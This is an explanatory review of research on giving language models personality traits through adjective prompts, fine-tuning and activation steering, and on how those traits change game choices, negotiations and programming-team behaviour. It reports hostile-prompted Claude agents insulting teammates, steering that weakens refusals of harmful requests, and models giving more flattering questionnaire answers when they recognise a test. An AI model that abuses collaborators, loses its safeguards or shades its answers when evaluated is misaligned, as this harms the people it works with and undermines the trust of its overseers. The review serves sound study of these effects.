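# Induced personality traits in language models and their effects on choices in games and agentic tasks

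## Personality traits, games and the difference between wording and decisions

An induced personality trait is a tendency, such as warmth or impulsiveness, that someone deliberately gives to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. The simplest way to do this is to describe a person with that trait in the model's instructions. Researchers also train the model further or alter its internal calculations while it runs. They then test the model with questionnaires, economic games, negotiations or programming tasks to see whether the trait has changed what the model does or mainly how it sounds.

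A personality prompt can change a model's wording without a similar change in its decisions. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, on a shared programming project. They told each copy that it was "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", and added four similar adjectives. The agents became abusive. One called a teammate an incompetent fool, and the share of message segments with hostile wording rose from 11.6% to 43.1%. Yet the teams reached an average of 12.4 project milestones, compared with 12.1 without the personality prompt. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, but the rated quality of the code did not fall either.

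With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same adjectives produced no hostile wording in the programming task, though the agents disagreed far more often. But when pairs of GPT-4o agents haggled over consumer goods, the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 37% to 1%. Someone judging only by rudeness would have expected problems from the Claude programmers but not from GPT-4o.

### What a trait is

In psychology, a trait is a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that stays fairly consistent over time and across situations. It describes a person's average, so one angry email does not make someone disagreeable. People vary a good deal around their own averages. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites estimates that differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary personality, meaning how kind or anxious someone is at a given moment. The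 rest is variation within the same person from one occasion to another.

People can also play kindly in one game and harshly in another, so a model that does this doesn't necessarily lack a personality trait. But some tendency has to carry over between games for "trait" to be the right word. The early evidence on prompted personas is discouraging. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that the story used to present a task explains several times more of the variation in behavior than the assigned persona does.

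Most experiments take their traits from the Big Five, five broad dimensions of personality. Openness runs from conventionality to curiosity, conscientiousness from carelessness to organization, and extraversion from reserve to sociability. Agreeableness runs from antagonism to cooperation, and neuroticism from calm to emotional volatility. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) describes highly agreeable people as trusting, helpful and often willing to compromise their own interests for others, so agreeableness is the obvious trait to test in games about sharing. Psychologists have long measured each dimension with pairs of opposed adjectives, called trait markers, such as unkind and kind or harsh and lenient. Keluskar and colleagues took their hostile prompt from these markers.

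A second set of traits, the Dark Triad, dates from 2002, when the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped three socially aversive traits that fall short of a clinical disorder. Machiavellianism is manipulation, indifference to morality and calculated self-interest. Narcissism is grandiosity and a need for admiration, and psychopathy is callousness and impulsiveness. The three traits overlap in people. They are especially hard to study in models, because a prompt that describes a Machiavellian nearly describes the misconduct that the experimenter then counts.

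### Four levels of effect

A change in personality can show at four levels, and an effect at one of them is only weak evidence of an effect at the others:

1. Questionnaire answers: the model rates statements about itself, for example whether it tends to trust people.
2. Tone: the model's wording becomes warmer, ruder, longer or more hesitant.
3. Stated choices: the model reads a hypothetical case and reports what it would do.
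4. Actions: the model makes a move in a game or uses a tool, and something happens as a result. A partner retaliates, the money runs out, a file disappears.

Personality psychologists sort their evidence in a similar way, into what people report about themselves, what others report about them, what an observer sees them do, and the record they build up in life. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies this scheme to AI agents. For a language model, the "others" are usually a second model that reads a transcript and rates it. These ratings capture only what appeared in that dialogue, which often means tone.

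Stated choices and actions are the hardest pair to distinguish. If researchers ask a model how much of a sum of money it would give a stranger, and the experiment ends with its answer, that answer is a stated choice, even if they tell the model the money is real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt. By the same test, an experiment does not measure actions if the model's choice changes nothing in its environment and the model receives no feedback. Even when an experiment does measure actions, their consequences are limited to the game or software, and the model cannot spend any money it wins.

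### The games

Economic games are useful here because the decision is a number or a move, separate from the language around it. In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
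| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The same dilemma arises with any payoffs that satisfy T > R > P > S, in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). T is the temptation to defect alone (here 5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, so cooperation can come from calculation as easily as from kindness.

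Three other games recur in the experiments:

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with a recipient who has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing.
- In the trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it on the way, and the trustee decides how much to send back.

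*Economic and social values in the brain* treats the dictator's gift in the dictator game as evidence of fairness and altruism. It uses both players' moves in the ultimatum game to measure fairness preferences, and the investor's transfer in a single round of the trust game to measure trust.

According to *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, people's fair and cooperative behavior correlates across these games and stays stable over time, and people who score high on politeness, one aspect of agreeableness, divide money more fairly in the dictator game. If a prompt has given a model something like agreeableness, its effect should also appear across games, as in humans. If a persona increases giving in the dictator game but doesn't change how much the model returns in the trust game, the effect looks more like a response to one particular question than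 a general trait.

### Measuring the size of an effect

Many of these studies report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean₁ − mean₀) / s_pooled

When the groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. Suppose one group gives away $40 out of $100 on average, another gives $45, and the standard deviation in both is $20. Then d = 5/20 = 0.25, which is a small effect by the usual rule of thumb that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

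Now suppose a researcher runs one model a hundred times under each of two personas. The average gifts are again $40 and $45, but the model gives nearly the same answer every time within each persona, so the standard deviation is only $2. Then d = 5/2 = 2.5, a very large effect by the same rule of thumb, although the persona still changed the average gift by $5.

*CogGym* (2026) found that models' answers varied less across repeated runs than people's answers to the same items. At a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's output), the runs recovered 72% of human variability for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. This may be one reason models often produce larger effect sizes than people do, a pattern that *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes in its review of earlier replications.

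In the GPT-4o programming teams, for example, Keluskar and colleagues measured how much of the agents' communication consisted of questions, disagreements and suggestions rather than acknowledgments of a teammate's contribution. The hostile prompt raised that share from 0.44 to 0.93, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.037, which gives d a magnitude of about 12.4. The researchers argue that this is not an artifact because the two sets of runs do not overlap. They are right that the shift is real, but the d value is useless for comparison with human studies, and "from 44% to 93%" is much easier to interpret. The same problem occurs outside personality research. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), which tested worked examples in prompts, found a d of 10.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and warns against reading it as a precise quantity. If every run is identical, the standard deviation is zero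 and d is undefined. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) had to leave some effect sizes blank for this reason.

Repeated runs also create false certainty. The standard error of d, in the formula that *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives, shrinks as the number of observations grows:

SE = √[(n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀))]

For a d of 0.5 with ten runs per condition, the 95% interval is about −0.39 to 1.39, so the effect could be zero. With a hundred runs per condition, the interval narrows to 0.22 to 0.78. The extra runs make the estimate more precise for one model under one pair of prompts, but add no information about other models or other wordings of the same trait. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected more than 258,000 questionnaire responses but treated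 the sample size as 25, the number of models. Raw changes, reported with the number of models and prompts, are therefore usually more informative than d alone.

### The profile a model starts with

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions, often using human ratings of its answers. This tuning gives the model a recognizable personality profile before anyone tries to induce a trait. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small instruction-tuned models with their base versions. The tuned models' self-reports showed more openness, more agreeableness and less neuroticism, and varied less between runs on most traits.

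Some of this may be the model giving socially desirable answers because it is being tested. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) varied the number of personality questions in each prompt. As the number increased from one to twenty, GPT-4's scores on positively viewed traits rose by about 1.2 human standard deviations, perhaps because twenty questions together are easier to recognize as a personality test.

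A model that already scores high on a trait has less room to rise than to fall. If it starts at 4.6 for agreeableness on a five-point scale, it can rise by 0.4 and fall by 3.6. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking for more neuroticism clearly raised it in dialogue, while asking for more agreeableness had a weaker effect, as this limit would predict. Openness fits less well because it also rose clearly, even though instruction tuning already seems to raise it.

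Keluskar and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their programming teams. A prompt for high agreeableness moved GPT-4o's communication measure only from 0.44 to 0.42, while a hostile prompt raised it to 0.93. They suggest that training has already saturated the trait. In bargaining, however, the same high-agreeableness prompt raised GPT-4o's deal rate from 37% to 71%. Apparently, a model that can hardly sound more cooperative can still accept many more offers. When a "kind" persona has no effect, the measure may have had little room to change.

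### Developers and operators

Companies that train a model's character need to know whether they are also training its decisions. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small open models toward "Thinking" or "Feeling", opposite traits in the Myers–Briggs personality questionnaire, and then prompted them to show the opposite trait. In a task about choosing between machines, a Feeling-trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Thinking prompt picked the less-tested machine 66.3% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the untrained model with the same prompt. The prompt had undone most of the training's effect, but not all of it. In another test, the opposing prompt reversed the trained tendency. If larger models behave similarly, a customer who writes a new persona over the developer's character may get a mixture of the two.

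People who deploy agents can usually change only the prompt. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied agents that take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md, and found that these files were highly effective at shaping what the agents did. An agent with a "Contrarian" file had a contradiction rate of 32.7%, compared with 10.6% for an "Explainer". But contradiction rates, message lengths and choice of topics mostly concern how an agent talks. An operator who gives a cautious persona to an agent with access to a payment account needs to know whether it will spend cautiously, and can't be sure of that from a careful-sounding transcript.

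## Inducing a trait with a prompt

Telling a model to be agreeable is too loose an instruction for an experiment, because different researchers would word it differently and it offers no way to ask for slightly more or less of the trait. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more controlled procedure that several later studies copy. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

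### The adjective method

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose trait markers. The researchers started from 70 bipolar adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had linked to the Big Five. They matched these to the narrower facets of each trait, such as trust or orderliness, and a psychometrician wrote extra adjectives to fill gaps. The final list has 104 adjectives in 52 pairs.
2. Set the level. Levels 1 to 4 use the low adjective with "extremely", "very", no qualifier and "a bit". Level 5 is "neither silent nor talkative", for example. Levels 6 to 9 use the high adjective, from "a bit" up to "extremely".
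3. Put the resulting description in the prompt, with an instruction to respond in a way that matches it.
4. Give the model a personality questionnaire whose items do not appear in the prompt, and see whether the scores follow the level.

With three of the extraversion markers, the description at two different levels would be:

- Level 4: "I'm a bit introverted, a bit silent, and a bit timid."
- Level 9: "I'm extremely extraverted, extremely talkative, and extremely bold."

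Level 5 differs from having no persona prompt. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that GPT-4o with no persona scored well above a human sample on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Asking such a model to be "neither unkind nor kind" should therefore make it less agreeable than usual.

Serapio-García and colleagues put a short biography and then the description before every question. The biographies, which included details such as a liking for remodeling homes or a peanut allergy, added some variety between runs. Later researchers moved the adjectives into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Keluskar and colleagues did this and replaced "I'm" with "You are". They preferred adjectives to free descriptions because a fixed list leaves the experimenter less room to choose convenient wording. *Psychometric Personality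 Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) kept only the "extremely" levels, to get the strongest response, and repeated the questionnaire check because it used different models.

### How well the scores followed the prompt

The original study used the IPIP-NEO, a questionnaire with 300 items such as "I am the life of the party". Serapio-García and colleagues ran it 2,250 times per model, once for each combination of five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies. They presented every item separately so that a model could not keep its answers consistent by looking back at earlier ones.

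In eleven of the twelve models, the average correlation between prompted level and score was at least 0.80. This was a rank correlation, which measures whether scores rise as the level rises but not by how much. The extraversion results show why that matters (7B means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model):

| Model | Rank correlation | Median score at level 1 | Median score at level 9 |
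|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 1.02 | 4.90 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 1.07 | 4.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.91 | 1.38 | 4.43 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.85 | 1.32 | 3.87 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 | 2.32 | 3.10 |

GPT-4o's scores covered almost the whole scale from 1 to 5. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores followed roughly the right order but moved less than one point between "extremely introverted" and "extremely extraverted", so the correlation of 0.80 does not indicate good control. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, but the larger ones had already come close to the limits of the questionnaire.

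The method also depends on instruction tuning. Before trying to shape any traits, the researchers gave each model two different Big Five questionnaires. Scores on the two were uncorrelated for the base version of Llama 2 70B but correlated at about 0.80 for the instruction-tuned version. The researchers left the base models out of the shaping experiments. The difference between the two versions fits their suggestion that whatever makes models good at following instructions also helps them imitate a personality, and it gives early support to the instruction-following account.

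The check is only partly independent of the prompt, because the researchers chose and supplemented the adjectives to cover the facets that the questionnaire measures, even though the prompt does not quote it. For example, one item in the study was "I value cooperation over competition", and one of the agreeableness markers is "cooperative". A model can connect the two with little more than knowledge of what the words mean. High scores show that the model understood the description and applied it consistently, which an experimenter needs to know before going further, but they don't show what it will do in a game.

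Serapio-García and colleagues also tested one task beyond questionnaires. They had the largest model of each family write social media posts under the same prompts, and a separate program estimated the writer's personality from the text. Prompted levels correlated with these estimates at 0.68 to 0.82 on average, depending on the model, which is strong evidence that the prompts affect tone. When prompted for extremely low openness, Google's Flan-PaLM 540B wrote posts with conservative political views. The researchers suspect bias in the training data, but the model may simply have taken the prompt's adjectives literally, since their marker list for low openness includes "socially conservative".

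### Other kinds of persona prompt

An adjective list describes a person, and the model has to infer what that person would do. How much it has to infer depends on the trait and the task. For example, "generous", which is on the agreeableness list, nearly determines how to divide $100, while "talkative" and "bold" give no indication of how to divide it.

Some researchers prompt the model with questionnaire-style statements, such as "I like to keep things tidy", which are more concrete than adjectives. If the same items, or near copies, also appear in the questionnaire used to check the trait, the check is close to worthless because the model only has to repeat its prompt.

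Free-form character descriptions can mention the behavior under study. For *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) wrote sixteen descriptions, one for each Myers–Briggs type, and had Llama 3.2 3B play the prisoner's dilemma in each role. Each type combines four either-or choices, such as Thinking or Feeling, and Qiu chose these types because an experimenter can change one choice at a time. Each description consists of the type's name and five traits. Three of the eight Feeling descriptions include the line "Value harmony and cooperation", and the model then had to answer COOPERATE or DEFECT.

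Qiu also tried prompts with only the type's name, and the Feeling types still cooperated more. If anything, the differences were slightly sharper. The official Myers–Briggs descriptions gave similar results. The effect therefore didn't require the word "cooperation", because the model already associates these labels with ways of playing. In another test, an agent with no assigned type cooperated more with opponents labeled as Feeling types. A bare label isn't a neutral prompt, even though it names no behavior, because it brings in a stereotype that the experimenter did not write and cannot inspect.

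Qiu's check on whether the model had adopted the personas is weak for a similar reason. To test Thinking against Feeling, Qiu asked the model whether it would settle a disagreement by logical consistency or by considering people's feelings. The answers matched the assigned type 95.6% of the time, but the question almost defines the two types.

Behavior-specific personas come closest to telling the model which option to choose. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) bases its personas on the theory of planned behavior, in which attitudes, social norms and a sense of control shape people's intentions, and intentions lead to action. Each persona pairs an attitude toward risk with an intention. One ends, "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the bolder option." The task is a foraging game in which locations with larger rewards also carry a higher chance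 of attack. The personas never mention the game, but an agent told to lean toward the bolder option has little left to infer except which option that is.

Okada and colleagues compared three forms of prompt on Llama 3.3 70B, using five levels of each and ten agents per level. They summarized each agent's choices as a risk value, where 1 is neutral, lower values are cautious and higher values are risk-seeking. Planned-behavior personas moved the average from 0.00 to 1.34, and plain labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person" moved it from 0.00 to 1.35. With statements in the style of the Big Five, which describe broad traits, the average ranged only from 0.07 to 0.92, so the average agent was never risk-seeking.

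Prompts based on the theory of planned behavior therefore worked no better than prompts that simply named the disposition. The effect seems to depend on how closely the wording describes the behavior. Experimenters face a tradeoff, because the prompts that change behavior most reliably also provide the least evidence about personality. A model told that its persona intends to take risks is following an instruction when it takes them, but if a persona described only as imaginative and curious takes more risks, the model must have supplied some connection between those traits and risk-taking.

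### Intermediate levels

On questionnaires, intermediate levels mostly produce intermediate scores. Behavior is less orderly. In a larger test, with 50 agents per persona, Okada and colleagues got these risk values from their main series:

| Persona, in brief | Average risk value |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; intends to take the safe option | 0.00 |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise; leans toward the safer option | 0.00 |
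| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; leans toward the bolder option | 1.40 |
| Taking risks for a larger reward is worthwhile; intends to go for the bold option | 1.46 |

The rank correlation is 0.94, but the five personas produced only about three kinds of behavior. Every agent with either cautious persona chose the safest location on every trial, so "lean toward the safer option" had the same effect as a firm intention to avoid risk. The estimation method capped the value at 1.5, which may hide some of the difference between the two least cautious personas.

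Okada and colleagues needed a cautious agent that still moved around. For their "averse" profile, they used a persona that believed in choosing the highest average payoff and weighing gains and losses evenly. That description is risk-neutral, but the persona had a risk value of 0.33, and they chose it for how the agents behaved rather than for the persona's wording. The choice was sensible, and it is a reason not to take the names of personas in any study at face value.

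The nine-level adjective scale has its own weak point in the middle. Going from level 7 to level 8 only adds "very", but going from level 4 to level 6 replaces every adjective with its opposite. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, GPT-4-Turbo took more risks with gains as openness rose within the low levels, and again from the middle level upward, as people do. Over the whole scale, however, it took fewer risks as openness rose. The researchers suggest that the model responded more to particular adjectives, which change between the two halves, than to one underlying dimension. GPT-4o kept a consistent order across the whole scale, though no level made it risk-seeking with gains. An experiment that tests only two levels, one from each half, cannot detect this kind of break.

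### Effects on other traits

A prompt meant to change one trait can also change others. When Serapio-García and colleagues shaped one trait at a time in a 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, openness scores stayed near the midpoint of 3 no matter which other trait they targeted. Conscientiousness and neuroticism scores shifted more, but not as much as when prompts targeted them directly. The effect was stronger for GPT-4o in the risk study, where prompts for higher conscientiousness clearly lowered neuroticism and left the other three traits almost unchanged.

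The adjectives themselves could account for some of this spillover between traits. The first low-conscientiousness marker is "unsure", which sounds anxious, and the neuroticism list contrasts "level-headed" with "impulsive", which sounds like a contrast in self-discipline. The Big Five traits are also weakly correlated in people, so a model that has learned human personality well should show some spillover. The questionnaire scores alone can't separate these explanations. Under either one, if a conscientiousness prompt makes an agent gamble less, lower neuroticism may have contributed.

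Specifying all five traits in a prompt leaves none to chance, but it weakens control over each. Serapio-García and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of extremely high and extremely low traits. In Flan-PaLM 540B, the average gap between low and high scores shrank from 3.67 points when the prompt specified one trait to 2.53 when it specified all five. In the 8B version, the gap fell from about 2 points to 0.62, so the smaller model barely expressed the traits it was assigned.

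Broad trait prompts can also change how an agent learns. Okada and colleagues criticized the Big Five statements for this, because those personas changed how quickly agents appeared to adjust after an attack. The criticism seems unfair, because in their own results the average learning rate varied more across the planned-behavior levels (0.10 to 0.73) than across the Big Five levels (0.59 to 1.00). Part of the planned-behavior range probably comes from agents that never left the safest location, since their choices reveal almost nothing about learning.

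### Hostile adjectives and refusals

Prompting for low agreeableness requires words such as "immoral", "dishonest" and "unkind", which describe behavior that models have had a good deal of training against. Keluskar and colleagues suspect that such words trigger reactions related to safety training, besides any change in agreeableness. In the programming teams, the hostile adjectives raised the share of questions, disagreements and suggestions to between 93% and 95% in GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1, although DeepSeek's agents mainly made more suggestions while those of GPT-4o and Grok-3 mainly disagreed more. With a milder description of the same trait, the share ranged from 44% to 89%. The similar totals under the hostile prompt are equally consistent with a shared safety reaction and with all three models obeying an unmistakable instruction. Unflattering words in general do not seem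 to be the cause, because prompts for low conscientiousness are also unflattering but produced no comparable shift in how the agents communicated.

A model may also refuse outright to adopt a trait, and the questionnaire check cannot reveal this. Serapio-García and colleagues recorded whichever rating the model assigned the highest probability, so even a model that would have declined to play a dishonest person received a score. In a negotiation, a refusal to take part could be mistaken for stubbornness, since both end without a deal. Keluskar and colleagues therefore looked at the offers as well as the outcomes. GPT-4o agents with the hostile prompt moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 95% without it, so they were still bargaining even though they almost never accepted.

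## Inducing a trait by fine-tuning or by changing activations

A persona prompt doesn't change the model, so the persona disappears without the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Activation steering instead changes the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. Either method can, in principle, give a model a trait without naming it in the instructions, which would make the resulting behavior harder to explain as instruction-following. In practice, researchers often still use instructions, either when they test the model or in the text they use to find the trait.

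### Training on labeled dialogue

Fine-tuning needs examples of how people with the trait write. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, started with 846,304 Facebook posts that came with their authors' Big Five scores. They trained five copies of Llama 3 8B, one per trait, to write like high or low scorers. They then used these copies to influence another model's replies in 10,000 everyday conversations. Before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every candidate a score, and the researchers added the two models' scores together:

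combined score = base model's score + γ × trait model's score

A larger γ gives the trait model more influence. The method produced 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 for each trait, with high-trait and low-trait replies to the same opening lines.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and 70B on these dialogues in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the replies, while direct preference optimization trains it to prefer one reply over its opposite, such as a high-openness reply over a low-openness one. Li and colleagues report that both methods outperform prompting on questionnaires, but the margin is small. On a scale from 1 to 5, instructing the 70B model to show high or low traits gave average scores of 5.0 and 1.6, and supervised fine-tuning gave 5.0 and 1.3. Putting ten of the dialogues in the prompt worked less well, averaging 4.1 and 2.2.

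Training on dialogues can give a model phrasing and habits that an adjective list leaves out. The model also picks up whatever else the writers had in common. For example, the Facebook users had a median age of 22.

The trained models still received a prompt naming the trait and its level during testing, so the questionnaire results don't show that the trait had become independent of instructions. Liu and colleagues' Feeling-trained Llama 3.2 3B is better evidence, because its training still had some effect when the model was prompted for the opposite trait. Training a model on questionnaire answers would take less work than building a set of dialogues, but a similar questionnaire would then not be a real test of the trait. The same problem arises with prompts made from questionnaire items.

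### Adding a direction to the activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called an activation. Activation steering assumes that a trait corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations, so moving an activation in that direction should strengthen the trait.

Contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, finds the direction by comparing activations from contrasting examples. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* paper (Chen and colleagues, 2025) automated the process for character traits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the automated version needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied it to both ends of each Big Five trait:

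1. A strong language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one suppressing it. It also writes forty questions likely to bring the trait out.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, while the researchers record its activations.
3. At a chosen layer, the researchers average the activations for each set of responses and subtract one average from the other: x = mean(a with trait) − mean(a without trait).
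4. They remove the persona prompts and ask the remaining questions. As the model answers, they add a multiple of x to its activations at that layer: a′ = a + βx.

Here a is the original activation, a′ is the steered activation and β is the steering strength.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two responses with the trait have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two responses without it have (2, 2) and (2, 4), which average (2, 3). The steering vector is then x = (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1). If the model's activation on a new question is (1, 2), adding x at a strength of 0.5 changes it to (2.5, 1.5), and a strength of −0.5 changes it to (−0.5, 2.5). A strength of 4 gives (13, −2), which is far from the activations of all four responses. The later layers then receive values unlike their usual inputs, which is one reason strong steering can produce nonsense.

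Feng and colleagues extracted their vectors from Qwen2.5-7B and had GPT-4.1-mini grade how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100:

| Trait | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

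In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits, steering made one 8-billion-parameter model much more hyperbolic and impolite but no more respectful or dependable. The model already sounded dependable without steering, so there was no room for an increase. Self-interest, perhaps the most relevant trait for a game about sharing money, barely appeared even at the highest steering strength. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but other undesirable traits were easy to induce, such as carelessness, which rose from 2.8 to 96.2.

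The values of β in different papers are not comparable, because their effect depends on the length of the steering vector and on where and how often researchers add it. Feng and colleagues used values up to 2, and other researchers have used maximums of 0.4 and 20.

### Detecting a trait and steering it

A direction in a model's activations can detect a trait well without being good at producing it. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B complete a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters and explain each answer. The model strongly agreed that it felt little concern for others when answering as Logan Roy from *Succession*, but disagreed when answering as Tony Soprano. They then had the model answer unrelated questions in character and used linear regression to find the directions that best predicted each trait score.

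These directions cleanly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait, so they worked well as detectors. Steering was less reliable. When the model had to choose five of ten statements to describe itself, the extraversion direction could move its choices from introverted to extraverted, although the change came in steps. Steering no longer changed these choices when the prompt also described an extraverted character. Frising and Balcells saw little effect in open-ended answers. Steering strengths above 0.4 in either direction produced gibberish.

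This result counts against the idea that steering goes deeper than a prompt, but the override test covered only one trait and one kind of character. The way Frising and Balcells found their directions may also have contributed. *The Steerable Self* compared methods on small Llama models and found that activation addition was the most consistent at both increasing and decreasing a trait, while steering with a probe, a direction trained to detect the trait, was unreliable. Frising and Balcells used regression, which also finds the direction that best predicts a trait, and that direction may not be the one that causes the model to express it.

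### Effects on other traits, coherence and safety

As with prompts, steering toward one trait can change others, sometimes as much as the intended one. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) compared Llama 3 8B steered toward high openness with the same model steered toward low openness. The high-openness version was rated 3.1 points higher in openness on a five-point scale, but also 3.5 points lower in neuroticism. The researchers then made the five trait directions exactly perpendicular to one another. The differences were still 2.9 points for openness and 3.0 for neuroticism, and the text became less fluent.

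Bhandari and colleagues think their vectors move the model along a broader social dimension. The ratings may have exaggerated this, because one model, GPT-4o-mini, judged all five traits and may have rated pleasant text more favorably on all of them. Feng and colleagues are more optimistic about controlling traits separately. When they added an outgoing vector to a compassionate one, extraversion and agreeableness both rose. A single pleasantness dimension could explain that result, but it less easily explains why subtracting the compassionate vector lowered agreeableness while extraversion stayed high.

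Other attempts to combine traits suggest that the truth is somewhere in between. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) found that simply adding several trait vectors fails because they interfere with each other, so it adjusted the vectors to reduce their overlap. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted joint vectors from characters who scored high on two traits. The two single-trait vectors explained part of each joint vector but left a substantial part unexplained.

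Steering can also have side effects on behaviors other than personality traits. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tracked 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness and concision, in three small models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviors tested showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so simply adding a vector cannot explain these effects. Some effects were asymmetric. For example, in Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Much of the overall pattern reflected whether the model elaborated or kept its answers short. A steered negotiator might therefore behave differently partly because it writes longer messages.

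Strong steering also makes the text worse. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors. As steering strength increased, trait expression generally rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. Average relevance was 44 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 80 with prompts. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) also describes diminishing returns and a tradeoff between expressing a trait and writing well.

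*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that steering toward low openness sometimes makes a model refuse to interact. As with hostile prompts, an experimenter could mistake this refusal for a decision. Steering for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, according to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), although the paper's method reduces this effect. When a steered agent breaks a rule, an experimenter therefore has to consider whether the trait caused it or steering weakened the safety training.

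### Steering with single features

A vector made by subtracting averages contains everything that differs between the two sets of responses. If the outgoing responses are also longer and use more exclamation marks, the vector will carry those differences too. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate such ingredients. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large collection of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature has its own direction and, ideally, one recognizable meaning. Researchers can steer with a single feature using

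a′ = a + βφd

where d is the feature's direction and φ is its highest activation during the autoencoder's training. Multiplying by φ keeps the change close to the sizes that occur naturally.

*From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) uses this method to trace personality from a model's internal features to its behavior. It follows the psychologist David Funder's idea that researchers should study persons, situations and behaviors together. Here the "person" is an internal feature of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the "situation" is a scenario in which the model gives advice, and the "behavior" is the model's performance on social tasks.

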